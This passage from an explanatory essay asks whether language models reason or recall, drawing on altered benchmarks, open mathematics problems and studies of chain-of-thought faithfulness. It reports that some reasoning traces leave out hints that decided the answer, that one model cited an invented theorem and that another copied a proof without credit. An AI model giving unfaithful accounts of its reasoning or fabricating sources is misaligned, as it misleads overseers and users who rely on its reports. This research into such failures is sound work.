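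The researchers also tested five small open models, and the best of them got no more than about half of the questions right. Here recall is only one possible cause. When the researchers had GPT-4o classify the individual steps in the small models' traces, it judged only about half of them logically sound. Some of the rest restated a clue, but between a quarter and a third contained faulty deductions or started from false premises. A model that reasons this badly may fail a new puzzle without having remembered the old one. (The classifier agreed with human judges only 71% of the time, so these proportions are rough.)

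Sánchez Salido and colleagues devised an alteration that works for almost any multiple-choice exam. They replace the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the correct option. For example, if a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Perth, the altered version replaces Canberra with "None of the other answers". The researchers argue that memorisation is no longer enough, because the wording of the correct option is unrelated to the question and a model has to rule out each of the others.

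"None of the Others" tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from an unpublished Spanish university entrance exam, before and after the correct option was replaced with "None of the other answers". Every model did worse on the altered questions, with accuracy falling by between 10% and 93%. These are relative falls, so a drop from 60% of questions correct to 54% counts as 10%.

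| Model | MMLU in English, original | With "None of the other answers" | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 9% | 86% |

The falls are striking, but the test doesn't separate recall from reasoning as cleanly as the researchers suggest. Someone who remembers that the capital is Canberra can see that it isn't on the list and choose "None of the other answers", which takes a stored fact and one very simple inference. The test mainly stops a model from succeeding by picking the option most closely associated with the question.

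GPT-3.5's score of 9% suggests another cause. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model was biased against the correct one. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from their training data that "none of the others" is often an option in exams but seldom the right answer. Such a pattern would lower scores here, but following it doesn't involve remembering the answer to the particular question.

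The average fall was 57% on MMLU and still 50% on the unpublished exam, which the models almost certainly hadn't seen. Contamination may account for the difference between those two figures, but it can hardly account for most of the fall. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026), a later summary of the work, stresses that models explicitly trained to reason lost substantially less, and that size was a poor guide to how much a model would lose.

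### New rules

A tester can also change the rules of the task, which the alterations so far have left alone. In base 9, for example, 17 + 24 is 42, because 7 + 4 makes one nine with two left over. A model that applies a general method for addition should be able to carry at nine instead of ten, while one that relies on the sums it has seen will probably answer 41.

Wu and colleagues tested this idea in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2024) by changing one of the usual assumptions in familiar tasks, including programming and chess. The models of the time did substantially worse on the altered versions. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2024), McCoy and colleagues found that models also do worse on unusual examples of a task even when its rules are unchanged. They argued that next-word prediction affects everything a model does, so models handle common material better than rare material. Both results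 fit approximate retrieval, but they also fit a reasoner that has had little practice with the unusual versions, just as most adults can add in base 9 if somebody explains it but make more mistakes than in base 10.

Rao and colleagues' 2026 study separates logical operators from their usual names. A logical operator combines two true-or-false inputs into one output. AND, for instance, gives "true" only when both inputs are true. The researchers gave made-up names to four less common operators and defined each in the prompt with a table of its outputs. One of them, BLIF, gives "true" only when the first input is true and the second is false. A question might ask for (A BLIF B) BLIF C when A is true and B and C are false. A BLIF B is true, and true BLIF false is also true, so the correct answer is "true". A model that fell back on AND would answer "false".

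Each chain repeated one operator up to ten times. On chains of five, GPT-4o scored 99.5% with both the familiar operators and the new ones, and o3-mini scored 100% with both. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 97.5% with the familiar operators and 98.5% with the new ones. Llama 3.1 70B scored 98.5% with the familiar operators but 87.5% with the new ones, and this 11-point gap grew to 28 points on chains of eight.

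To check whether the new names caused Llama's trouble, the researchers also renamed XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true, to ZENT. Llama scored at least 92% on ZENT in the longer chains, so an unfamiliar name didn't confuse it much. Either the less common rules themselves were difficult for Llama, or it recognised XOR from its table.

An earlier version of the test had produced a large gap for GPT-4o as well. With answers limited to 256 tokens, GPT-4o scored 98% on XOR and 44% on ZENT, the same operator under an unfamiliar name. When the researchers raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, its ZENT score rose to 100%. The model had been writing longer answers for ZENT, and the limit had cut them off. By contrast, asking for shorter answers had not eliminated the failures in Apple's Tower of Hanoi test.

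GPT-4o could still fail when it answered too briefly. On chains of two, it usually answered questions about an operator called TARN in about five tokens and got 36% right. On chains of three, it wrote about 320 tokens and got 98% right. It did better on the longer problems because it worked them out. In a separate run, telling it to show its steps raised its score on chains of two from 33% to 100%. A tester who had used only chains of two might have concluded that GPT-4o couldn't apply a new rule.

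With AND and OR, GPT-4o answered correctly in a single token even on chains of five. A chain of ANDs is true only if every input is true, which a model could check within one forward pass, so this result doesn't establish Rao and colleagues' claim of pure retrieval. The mistakes are better evidence of recall. Claude Sonnet 4 got 14 two-step chains wrong with DREM, an operator that is true when its inputs match, and all 14 wrong answers were the ones AND would have given. With only two possible answers, some of these matches could be coincidence, but 14 out of 14 is very unlikely. The model seems to have sometimes applied the familiar operator instead of the one in the prompt.

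Other mistakes had a different cause. On chains of seven, Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors, and in every one its written steps correctly reached "true" before it answered "false". When the researchers told it to look up each step explicitly in the table, these errors disappeared. Someone marking only the final answers would have counted them as failures to apply the rule.

The new operators are a fairly mild change of rules. Truth tables are standard material in logic courses, and BLIF is a new name for "A and not B", which appears in many programs. The successful models probably used a stored procedure for reading truth tables, but they had to apply it to a table in the prompt and carry each result into the next step. That counts as reasoning under the definition used here, though of a simple kind.

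### What the newest models still get wrong

The criticism that language models fail as soon as the wording changes applies to older systems. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 failed when familiar names were replaced with meaningless ones, but the best of the newest models in these studies, from early 2026, do not. Gemini 3.1 Pro can solve planning problems with hundreds of renamed objects about as reliably as a specialised program. New logical operators also cause little difficulty, at least in short chains, since even models from 2024 and 2025 could apply them when they had room to write out the steps.

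Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 still got look-alike riddles wrong more than half the time when they answered briefly. The contrast may arise because a page of random strings, or an operator called BLIF, is obviously new, while a riddle with one number changed looks like the original. The newest models may therefore be able to work out the answer but fail to detect that the riddle has changed. If so, most of the errors should disappear when the prompt warns that the riddle may have changed, or when the model uses a longer reasoning trace to reread the question. The structured prompts in "Phantom Recall" removed only some of the errors, but that paper tested models that are now more than a year old.

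The results on invented facts are harder to explain this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could hardly have mistaken a passage full of fictitious people for a familiar one, and it rarely gave the real-world answer. Yet it made nearly twice as many mistakes on these passages as on the factual ones. The researchers don't know why. More reasoning may not fix the problem, since GPT-OSS-20B's gap between the two kinds of passage was no smaller at its highest reasoning setting.

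## Problems whose answers the model cannot have seen

When a tester alters a familiar question, the model may still recall the original, which can help or hurt its performance. The tester can avoid this by asking a question that nobody had answered when the developers collected the training data. If the model answers correctly, it can't have recalled the answer whole.

New questions are easy to make, but most of them are weak tests of reasoning. The sum of two random ten-digit numbers almost certainly appears nowhere in the training data, but a pocket calculator can find it without reasoning. A new school problem about apples may only require the same pattern as thousands of old ones. A better test uses problems unlike any with a known solution, and the tester needs good evidence that nobody has published the answer.

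### Finding out what a model has already seen

Most benchmarks are public, so testers often start by checking how much of a benchmark a model has already seen. For *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, researchers gave six models two gap-filling tests on 513 MMLU questions. In one test, they removed a wrong answer option. On average, the models reproduced it exactly in 14.2% of cases and got at least half of its words in 45.8%. In the other, they removed the longest word in the question, which the models restored 47.4% of the time. The researchers counted a question as contaminated if a model passed either test, and on average 72.5% of the questions met that criterion.

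That figure is probably much too high. Anyone who knows some biology can fill the gap in "Which gas do plants absorb during ___?" without having seen the question. A missing wrong option can be easy to guess too. If the other three options read "true, true", "true, false" and "false, false", the fourth must be "false, true". The exact matches are better evidence, although some of those may also be guesses. When the researchers searched the web, they found a substantial part of the wording together with the answer for only 13.8% of the questions, but the training data may cover more than a web search does.

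DeepSeek-R1's results look wrong. It never restored a hidden word, while every other model did so at least half the time. It also answered only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, barely better than guessing. The paper infers that R1 had stored the gist of the questions without their wording. It seems more likely that the software misread R1's answers, since a smaller version of the model scored 72% on MMLU in the "None of the Others" study.

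To find out how much a model's score benefits from having seen a benchmark's questions, researchers can write a new benchmark that closely matches the old one. A team at Scale AI did this in 2024 with GSM1k, about a thousand new problems that match the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K in style and difficulty. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, by up to about 8%, and models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to show larger drops. The scores of the leading models of the time dropped little or not at all, so stored answers can't explain much of their performance on GSM8K. These models may still have relied on patterns from similar problems, because GSM1k was designed to resemble GSM8K.

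### The Erdős problems that GPT-5 looked up

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of research problems that don't resemble school exercises, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a website that lists which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had actually found existing papers that contained the solutions. Bloom explained that he listed a problem as open on the site when he didn't know of a solution.

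The search was useful because Bloom hadn't known about the papers. But GPT-5 hadn't worked out the answers, and it may not have recalled them from its parameters either, since it could search the web. Calling a problem open means only that the people who keep the list don't know of a solution. If a forgotten paper contains one, the argument from novelty fails.

### Questions that only their authors could answer

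In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten questions from their own research. They argued that AI systems had become so good at searching the literature that it was hard to distinguish searching from solving, so they chose questions whose answers they had proved but never posted or presented in public. They kept the proofs, each about five pages or less, encrypted until 13 February so that anyone could try the questions first.

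This first batch was informal, and nobody checked how much help a model had received. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says the company ran an internal model on all ten questions. According to siliconreckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, OpenAI also acknowledged that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful. Someone who tells a model which of its ideas to pursue has done part of the reasoning for it.

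For the second batch, the organisers ran every test themselves. Mathematicians contributed ten more problems with unpublished proofs of up to eight pages (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). In April the contributors tried candidate problems on several leading models, through a service that kept no data. No model solved any of the ten problems the organisers eventually used. They dropped two other candidates after a model found a published result that settled the problem almost at once.

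Four systems then had to answer the ten problems without human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and combine or check its attempts. Thirty specialists refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if they judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

| System | Problems passed | Cost |
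|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil missed one problem because of a technical fault, and faults also disrupted Momus's run. Between them, the systems passed seven of the ten problems. Since the proofs were unpublished, the systems are very unlikely to have passed any of these by recalling a stored answer.

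The individual problems are more informative than the totals. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently proved that a strip of paper can be twisted and joined into a Möbius band only if its length is more than √3 times its width. For First Proof, he replaced the paper with a surface made of triangles, which stretch along some edges and shrink along others. His published theorem assumes that paper doesn't stretch, so it doesn't apply to such a surface. Schwartz expected a good graduate student who knew his proof to solve the new problem fairly quickly, but thought someone who didn't know it might need years.

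Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed it line by line in places and kept his labels for the lines and points, without citing him. Both referees pointed out the missing credit, and the organisers wrote that such a solution from a human would have counted as plagiarism. Momus retrieved the right result, Schwartz's theorem, but cited it as if it already covered the new surface, and the referees rejected its answer. The three successful systems must have somehow identified which parts of his proof still worked when the triangles stretched.

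On a problem about random heat flow, ProofCouncil produced a correct proof that differed from the contributors' and established a stronger intermediate result. The contributors had needed four to five weeks for theirs. On a problem by Larry Guth of MIT, no system made substantial progress. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that does not appear in the earlier Guth paper it named. The supposed theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, and the model deduced the statement from it.

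Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that the systems tended to do best when a problem resembled a published result. They also noticed that the answers often went through routine steps in great detail but treated the hardest one superficially. Approximate retrieval would explain both patterns. But most students also find it easier to adapt a known proof than to invent one, and are vaguest about the steps they are least sure of.

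### The unit distance problem

First Proof's problems took their contributors between a few hours and a few months to solve, whereas the unit distance problem had been open for 80 years. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. With four points the most is five pairs, which you get by placing two equilateral triangles edge to edge. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n. More precisely, for any ε > 0, however small, it stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best arrangements anyone knew were based on square grids.

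On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. Recall is an especially poor explanation here, because specialists generally believed the conjecture. A model repeating the literature would have answered that the conjecture was probably true.

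Nine mathematicians, Alon, Bloom and colleagues, then wrote a shorter version of the proof with their assessments. They say that the proof "relies crucially" on ideas traceable, at least in retrospect, to three earlier lines of work. These belong mainly to algebraic number theory, while the problem is about points in a plane. One of them, the Golod–Shafarevich theorem, dates from 1964, so mathematicians had known some of the ideas for decades without combining them. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes two of the nine. Tim Gowers called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics", and Daniel Litt said it was the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself.

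Their praise is compatible with the list of earlier ideas, because a proof made largely of known parts can still be important if nobody had seen that the parts fit together.

### Sixty-eight chosen problems and two hundred random ones

Companies announce their successes but seldom say how many problems their models failed to solve. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore built a benchmark with a fixed list of open problems and a fixed budget. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe the 68 conjectures, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty from the 652 problems still open on his website in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so that a program can check the result. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, only an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers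 from 2022 or earlier.

Of the five models tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures and the others solved none. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on standard results that Lean's library lacks.

Progress outside the benchmark was much faster. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. None of the models Epoch had tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June, and the first of these solutions appeared after that, so none of the models should have learned one in training. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many problems its model attempted or what it spent on each, so the 17 can't be compared with Astra's score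 of two. Models trained from now on may have seen the 17 solutions, and Epoch suggests comparing such models only on conjectures still open at their training cutoff.

Bloom chose the hardest and most interesting problems he could find. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, took a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent mathematics preprints. They gave each one to GPT-5.6 Sol, then tried those it couldn't settle on GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and those still unsettled on GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models produced purported solutions to 125 of the conjectures, 70 of them counterexamples and 55 proofs. About 84% of these passed a check by a new copy of the same model. No human experts refereed them, so we don't know how many are correct.

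Many of the answers were less impressive than the total suggests. A reviewing model judged about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two rounds to be "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would routinely try them. For one number theory conjecture, the counterexample was the trivial group, a group with only one element, which the authors had probably meant to exclude. A model can refute a badly worded conjecture like this with very little reasoning, by running through a list of standard examples. In Astra Pro's round, where only the harder conjectures remained, the reviewing model judged that five of the six counterexamples changed known ingredients in a non-obvious way.

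### What a new answer leaves open

If nobody had solved a problem before the model did, the model had no stored answer to give. Several other explanations remain.

The model may have used a source that the testers overlooked, as happened in October 2025. Even careful researchers find this hard to rule out. Jenne and colleagues filtered their conjectures twice to remove any already settled, yet nine of the models' proofs concerned conjectures that a later preprint or revision had settled. In three of those cases, the model also gave its own argument. An overlooked source is much less plausible for the unit distance problem, on which specialists had written many papers, and for First Proof, whose contributors had never published their proofs.

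The model may also have made a great many attempts, of which one happened to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and they are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

A model with a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a thousand attempts. Someone who saw only the successful attempt would greatly overestimate the model's reliability.

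But repeated attempts are likely to produce a long proof only if the model is already good at choosing the steps. Suppose a proof requires 50 choices in a row, each with ten options of which only one works. Random guessing succeeds once in 10⁵⁰ tries, so a million attempts would hardly help. A model that makes each choice correctly 90% of the time succeeds about once in 200 tries, so a few hundred attempts would probably be enough.

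The published costs also suggest, though the evidence is limited, that the solutions did not come from a blind search. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems, and thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. That is about $200 a problem, enough for a lot of text but far too little for a blind search. The estimate may leave out problems on which Astra failed. In First Proof, extra attempts and checking did help. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed on the heat-flow problem after misquoting a theorem, at a cost of $11, while ProofCouncil, which mostly calls the same model, solved it for $313.

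The remaining possibility is that the model recombined known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum that starts with reproducing a solution from the training data and moves towards combining known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. They warn that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged existing work, and that an overlooked small change to a known method may be enough to solve even a famous problem.

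Mathematicians also recombine existing ideas, so if recombination isn't reasoning, much of published mathematics isn't reasoning either. For one First Proof problem, about sums of random weights, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov said that the main novelty in their own solution was noticing a connection to a well-known conjecture, which let them apply someone else's result. The proof about heat flow came from a group in which some members had the main idea and others knew how to make the necessary estimates.

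Kambhampati might reply that models still only retrieve. He told Quanta Magazine that a reasoning model has absorbed enough examples of what steps look like to start "stitching together" a plausible result, which can then be verified. This is a fair description of how the systems handled Schwartz's problem. But his own account of planning counts assembling known steps as planning, but not merely knowing them. Adapting a proof about paper to triangles that stretch requires such assembly, since a step that was valid for paper may fail for the triangles. If approximate retrieval includes getting such steps right, it is no longer an alternative to reasoning.

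The models still differ from good mathematicians, who would normally say so if they had borrowed Schwartz's argument, and would be unlikely to invent a theorem and attribute it to the person who set the problem. Such lapses would be serious in a colleague, but they concern honesty and reliability more than whether the successful proofs involved reasoning.

The experiments also test only part of what mathematicians do. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture only because Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Hamilton had invented a new kind of dynamics for them. Nobody has yet devised a good test of whether a model could make contributions like Thurston's and Hamilton's. In the study of random conjectures, 340 of the models' 410 responses introduced no definitions of their own. This is weak evidence that the models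 rarely form new concepts, because the prompts asked only for a proof or a counterexample, and a mathematician given the same instructions might not have introduced any definitions either.

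## What a model's written reasoning shows about how it got the answer

Most of the tests so far looked only at a model's final answer. Reasoning models also write a long text before they answer, and the obvious way to find out how a model reached its answer would be to read this trace. How much a reader can learn from it depends on three separate questions:

- Are the steps valid, meaning that each follows from the question and the earlier steps?
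- Does the answer causally depend on the trace, so that a different trace could have led to a different answer?
- Does the trace describe the computation that took place?

Suppose three pupils all answer 408 to 17 × 24. Anna remembers the product but writes out the working because her teacher requires it. Her steps are valid, but her answer doesn't depend on them and they don't describe how she got it. Ben writes 17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 4 = 58, then adds the two. His steps are invalid and give the right answer only because the errors cancel out, but they do describe how he got it. Clara tracks her partial results with private marks in the margin. Her answer depends on the marks, but her teacher can't read them.

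Researchers often call a model's written reasoning, or trace, "faithful" both when the answer causally depends on it and when it accurately describes how the model got the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* calls a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on, and proposes to test this by changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, separate the two meanings. They call a trace "load-bearing" if its words constrain what the model writes next, and "faithful" only if it matches the model's internal computation. We use "faithful" in that narrower sense here.

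### Checking the steps

In arithmetic and formal logic, a program can check every step, but a chain of valid steps doesn't guarantee that the model's answer follows from them. Rao and colleagues checked the 31 chains in which Claude Sonnet 4 correctly worked its way to "true" and then answered "false". They then showed each trace to Claude in a new conversation and asked what value the last step had produced. Claude got all 31 right, and GPT-4o got 30, so Claude could read the correct result in the text even though it had originally given the opposite answer.

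Models also give correct answers after invalid steps. Kambhampati's group showed this with mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find a path between two cells of a 30 × 30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of a search for the path, and the path itself. The search used A*, a standard algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the cell n with the lowest value of

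f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the number still to go. The trace lists each cell as the algorithm adds it to the list or finishes with it. A program can replay a model's trace and find any illegal operation, such as a move into a wall.

On new mazes of the kind it had trained on, one model found a legal path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of these paths came after a fully valid trace. A model trained on more open mazes, with loops, found a path 56.2% of the time, and 81.1% of these paths came after a valid trace. In another experiment, the researchers tested a model on mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training. On the hardest of these, only 51.8% of its correct paths came after a valid trace.

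Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that valid traces and correct answers are only loosely connected. These figures are weaker evidence for that than they may seem, because a single bad operation makes the whole trace invalid. An operation takes about five tokens, so a trace of 4,000 tokens contains about 800 operations. A model that got 99.9% of operations right, with independent mistakes, would write a valid trace of that length only 45% of the time. It could also make a mistake while exploring a dead end and still find the path. The invalid traces are therefore compatible with a model that follows A* nearly all the time.

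### Training on traces from the wrong maze

In a second experiment, the same researchers shuffled the training traces so that each maze had its own correct path but another maze's search record. The swapped traces had the right format but no connection to the problem. If traces help because the model carries out the search in writing, shuffling them should have removed the benefit.

| What the model trained on | Paths found, same kind of maze | Paths found, cave-like mazes |
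|---|---|---|
| Mazes and paths only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The swapped traces worked at least as well as the correct ones, although none of the traces this model wrote was valid for the maze it was given. The gap was larger on the more open mazes, at 89.1% for swapped traces and 56.2% for correct ones.

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct paths. The model trained on swapped traces improved from 83.3% to 99.5%. The model trained on correct traces from the open mazes improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This fall is unsurprising, because the reward did not depend on whether the trace was valid.

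So a model can benefit from intermediate text that has nothing to do with the problem. But a model trained on meaningful traces may still use their meaning. A model trained only on irrelevant traces has to learn to find the path in some other way, and may end up working quite differently. To find out whether a model trained on meaningful traces uses them, a tester would have to alter the traces while the model is solving a maze. The models were also small and solved only mazes, although the researchers report largely consistent results when they fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters.

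### Dots in place of words

An irrelevant trace might help because each extra token gives the model more computation before it answers. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested this by replacing the trace with a row of dots. In one task, 3SUM, the model must decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero when each digit position is summed separately and only the last digit of each sum counts. The numbers 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. A model with 34 million parameters reached 100% accuracy with dots. Without them it did much worse on the longer lists, even after five times as many training steps. On a second task, accuracy with dots was 94%.

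The dots helped only after the model was trained on both dots and worked traces whose steps could all be done at once. Traces in which later steps built on earlier results did not teach it to use the dots. The commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did not benefit from them.

Some newer models answer more accurately when given filler tokens, without any special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 counting tokens, such as "1 2 3", raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6% on questions that require adding two facts. Fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3's from 21.1% to 24.1%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which is what we would expect if the models use the extra tokens to work on the question. The gains are modest, but the text doesn't show the computation that produced them.

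Dots can't replace words on every problem. A written word can carry the result of one forward pass into the next, but a dot is the same whatever the model has computed. Dots therefore let the model do more computation in parallel, but not a longer series of steps. Pfau and colleagues show that a transformer with dots still can't solve problems outside TC⁰, the complexity class that a single forward pass is limited to.

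*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tests sequential problems of this kind, which resemble tracking several cups through a long series of swaps. Small models trained from scratch were right every time, at every length, when they could write a trace, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the trace's content. Open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, were given the same problem in words, and their accuracy also fell to the baseline without their traces. This is the best evidence that traces can carry real computation. But the mathematical argument doesn't require the trace to be faithful or even readable, so private marks like Clara's would work just as well.

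### Changing a step and watching the answer

When a model reasons in ordinary sentences, a tester needs to separate the effect of the words from the effect of having more tokens. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes comparing a direct answer with the answers a model gives after four kinds of trace: its own, a correct one supplied by the tester, a slightly corrupted one, and an irrelevant one of the same length. If the irrelevant trace helps as much as the model's own, the improvement probably doesn't come from the words. A different answer after the corrupted trace shows that the words did affect the result.

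In a large experiment, Jia and Mu took problems that Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, had answered correctly. They put an error in one step of each reasoning trace, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, compared with 22.3% on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of harder tasks.

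The researchers had corrupted numbers in GSM8K and statements in the other two, so the kind of error might have explained the difference. To check, they also tested false statements in GSM8K, which led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, and false numbers in the multi-step arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard, which did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty mattered much more than the kind of error.

Jia and Mu infer that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning. The model may instead have read the false step and corrected it, as someone who finds "2 + 2 = 7" in their notes will carry on with 4. A model that silently checked the step against the question would behave in the same way as one that had known the answer all along. A wrong answer that repeats the planted error is more informative, because the altered step must have influenced it. Even then, the model may also have relied on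 computation that it never wrote down, as *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out.

Another group measured the influence of every step. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, since revised to include newer models, start from the answer a model gives after its complete trace. They then cut the trace off after a particular step, make the model answer at once, and record the probability it gives to that same answer. They repeat this with the numbers in the step slightly changed. They make the comparison twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those changed as well. The step's score is

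TTS = ½ (|P₁ − P₁′| + |P₀ − P₀′|)

where P₁ and P₁′ are the probabilities with the original and the altered step after intact earlier steps, and P₀ and P₀′ are the same probabilities after altered ones. The first difference shows how far the model needs the step when everything else is in order. The second shows how far the step can lead to the answer when the rest is unreliable. Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.93 in the first comparison and from 0.30 to 0.20 in the second. The step then scores ½ (0.02 + 0.10) = 0.06.

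Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. In some of the decorative steps, the model appeared to be checking its own work.

The method probably misses some useful steps. A step that sets up an equation may affect the answer only through the lines that follow it. If the model has to answer immediately after that step, it can't work out the answer whether or not the equation is right, so the step scores close to zero. Later steps tended to score higher, which is consistent with this explanation.

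The researchers also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, and the models kept most of their accuracy. Deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. But they deleted the steps from finished traces, and once a trace contains "340 + 68", the model can complete the sum without the line in which it worked out 68.

A further test avoids this problem. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened traces and gave it new problems, so it had to work from the start without the kind of steps that had been deleted. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average trace fell from 732 tokens to 488, a reduction of a third (the paper gives it as 66%). A good part of the original text was evidently unnecessary. The test doesn't show how the model used the rest, and people's rough work also contains lines they could have left out.

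### Planting a hint

Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to test, because a tester who sees only text has nothing to compare the trace with. One solution is to add a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. *Lie to Me* (2026) also mentions hints placed in metadata or related to how the answers are graded. If the model chooses B with the hint and another option without it, the hint has almost certainly influenced the answer. The tester then checks whether the trace mentions the hint.

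Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known experiment of this kind in their 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Jia and Mu's summary, reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. A trace can therefore omit something that decided the answer, and mislead a reader about why the model gave it.

A trace that omits a hint may still have affected the answer. "Measuring AI Reasoning" cites a 2025 objection by Zaman and Srivastava that many of these tests expect a trace to mention every influence on the answer. A hint can act through the trace without being mentioned in it, for instance by leading the model to write arguments for the hinted answer that then determine its choice.

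*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes that information may take from the prompt to the answer, either through the trace or directly. In its terms, a trace is necessary if changing it would change the answer, and complete if it contains all the relevant information from the prompt. The arguments for B could be necessary without being complete. A trace could also match the answer perfectly without having caused it, as Anna's working does.

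A model may treat planted hints differently from the influences present in ordinary use, but researchers have also found unfaithful traces without planting anything. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model might answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". Each trace may look reasonable by itself, but the contradiction suggests that something other than the stated reasons, perhaps a tendency to say yes, affected at least one of the answers.

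A November paper looks for unfaithfulness inside ordinary traces. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, first work out which earlier steps each step needs for its justification. In the example of 17 × 24, "340 + 68 = 408" needs the two products and nothing else. Then they measure how strongly the model's predictions depend on those steps and how strongly on the rest of the text. If an earlier remark that the answer should be about 400 also makes "408" more probable, the model is using something that its stated argument doesn't include. The total dependence is

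D = D₁ + D₂

where D₂ comes from the steps that justify the prediction and D₁ is what the other earlier text adds. The unfaithful share is D₁/D.

On mathematical questions and questions that combine several facts, Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between unfaithfulness and correct answers, so a correct answer is little evidence of whether the written reasoning is faithful. Models did tend to be less certain of an answer when it depended more on text outside its stated justification. Their measure of unfaithfulness covers only how a model's predictions depend on its text. Finding out which method the model used would require looking inside it, and researchers who have done this have found models using a different method from the one they describe.

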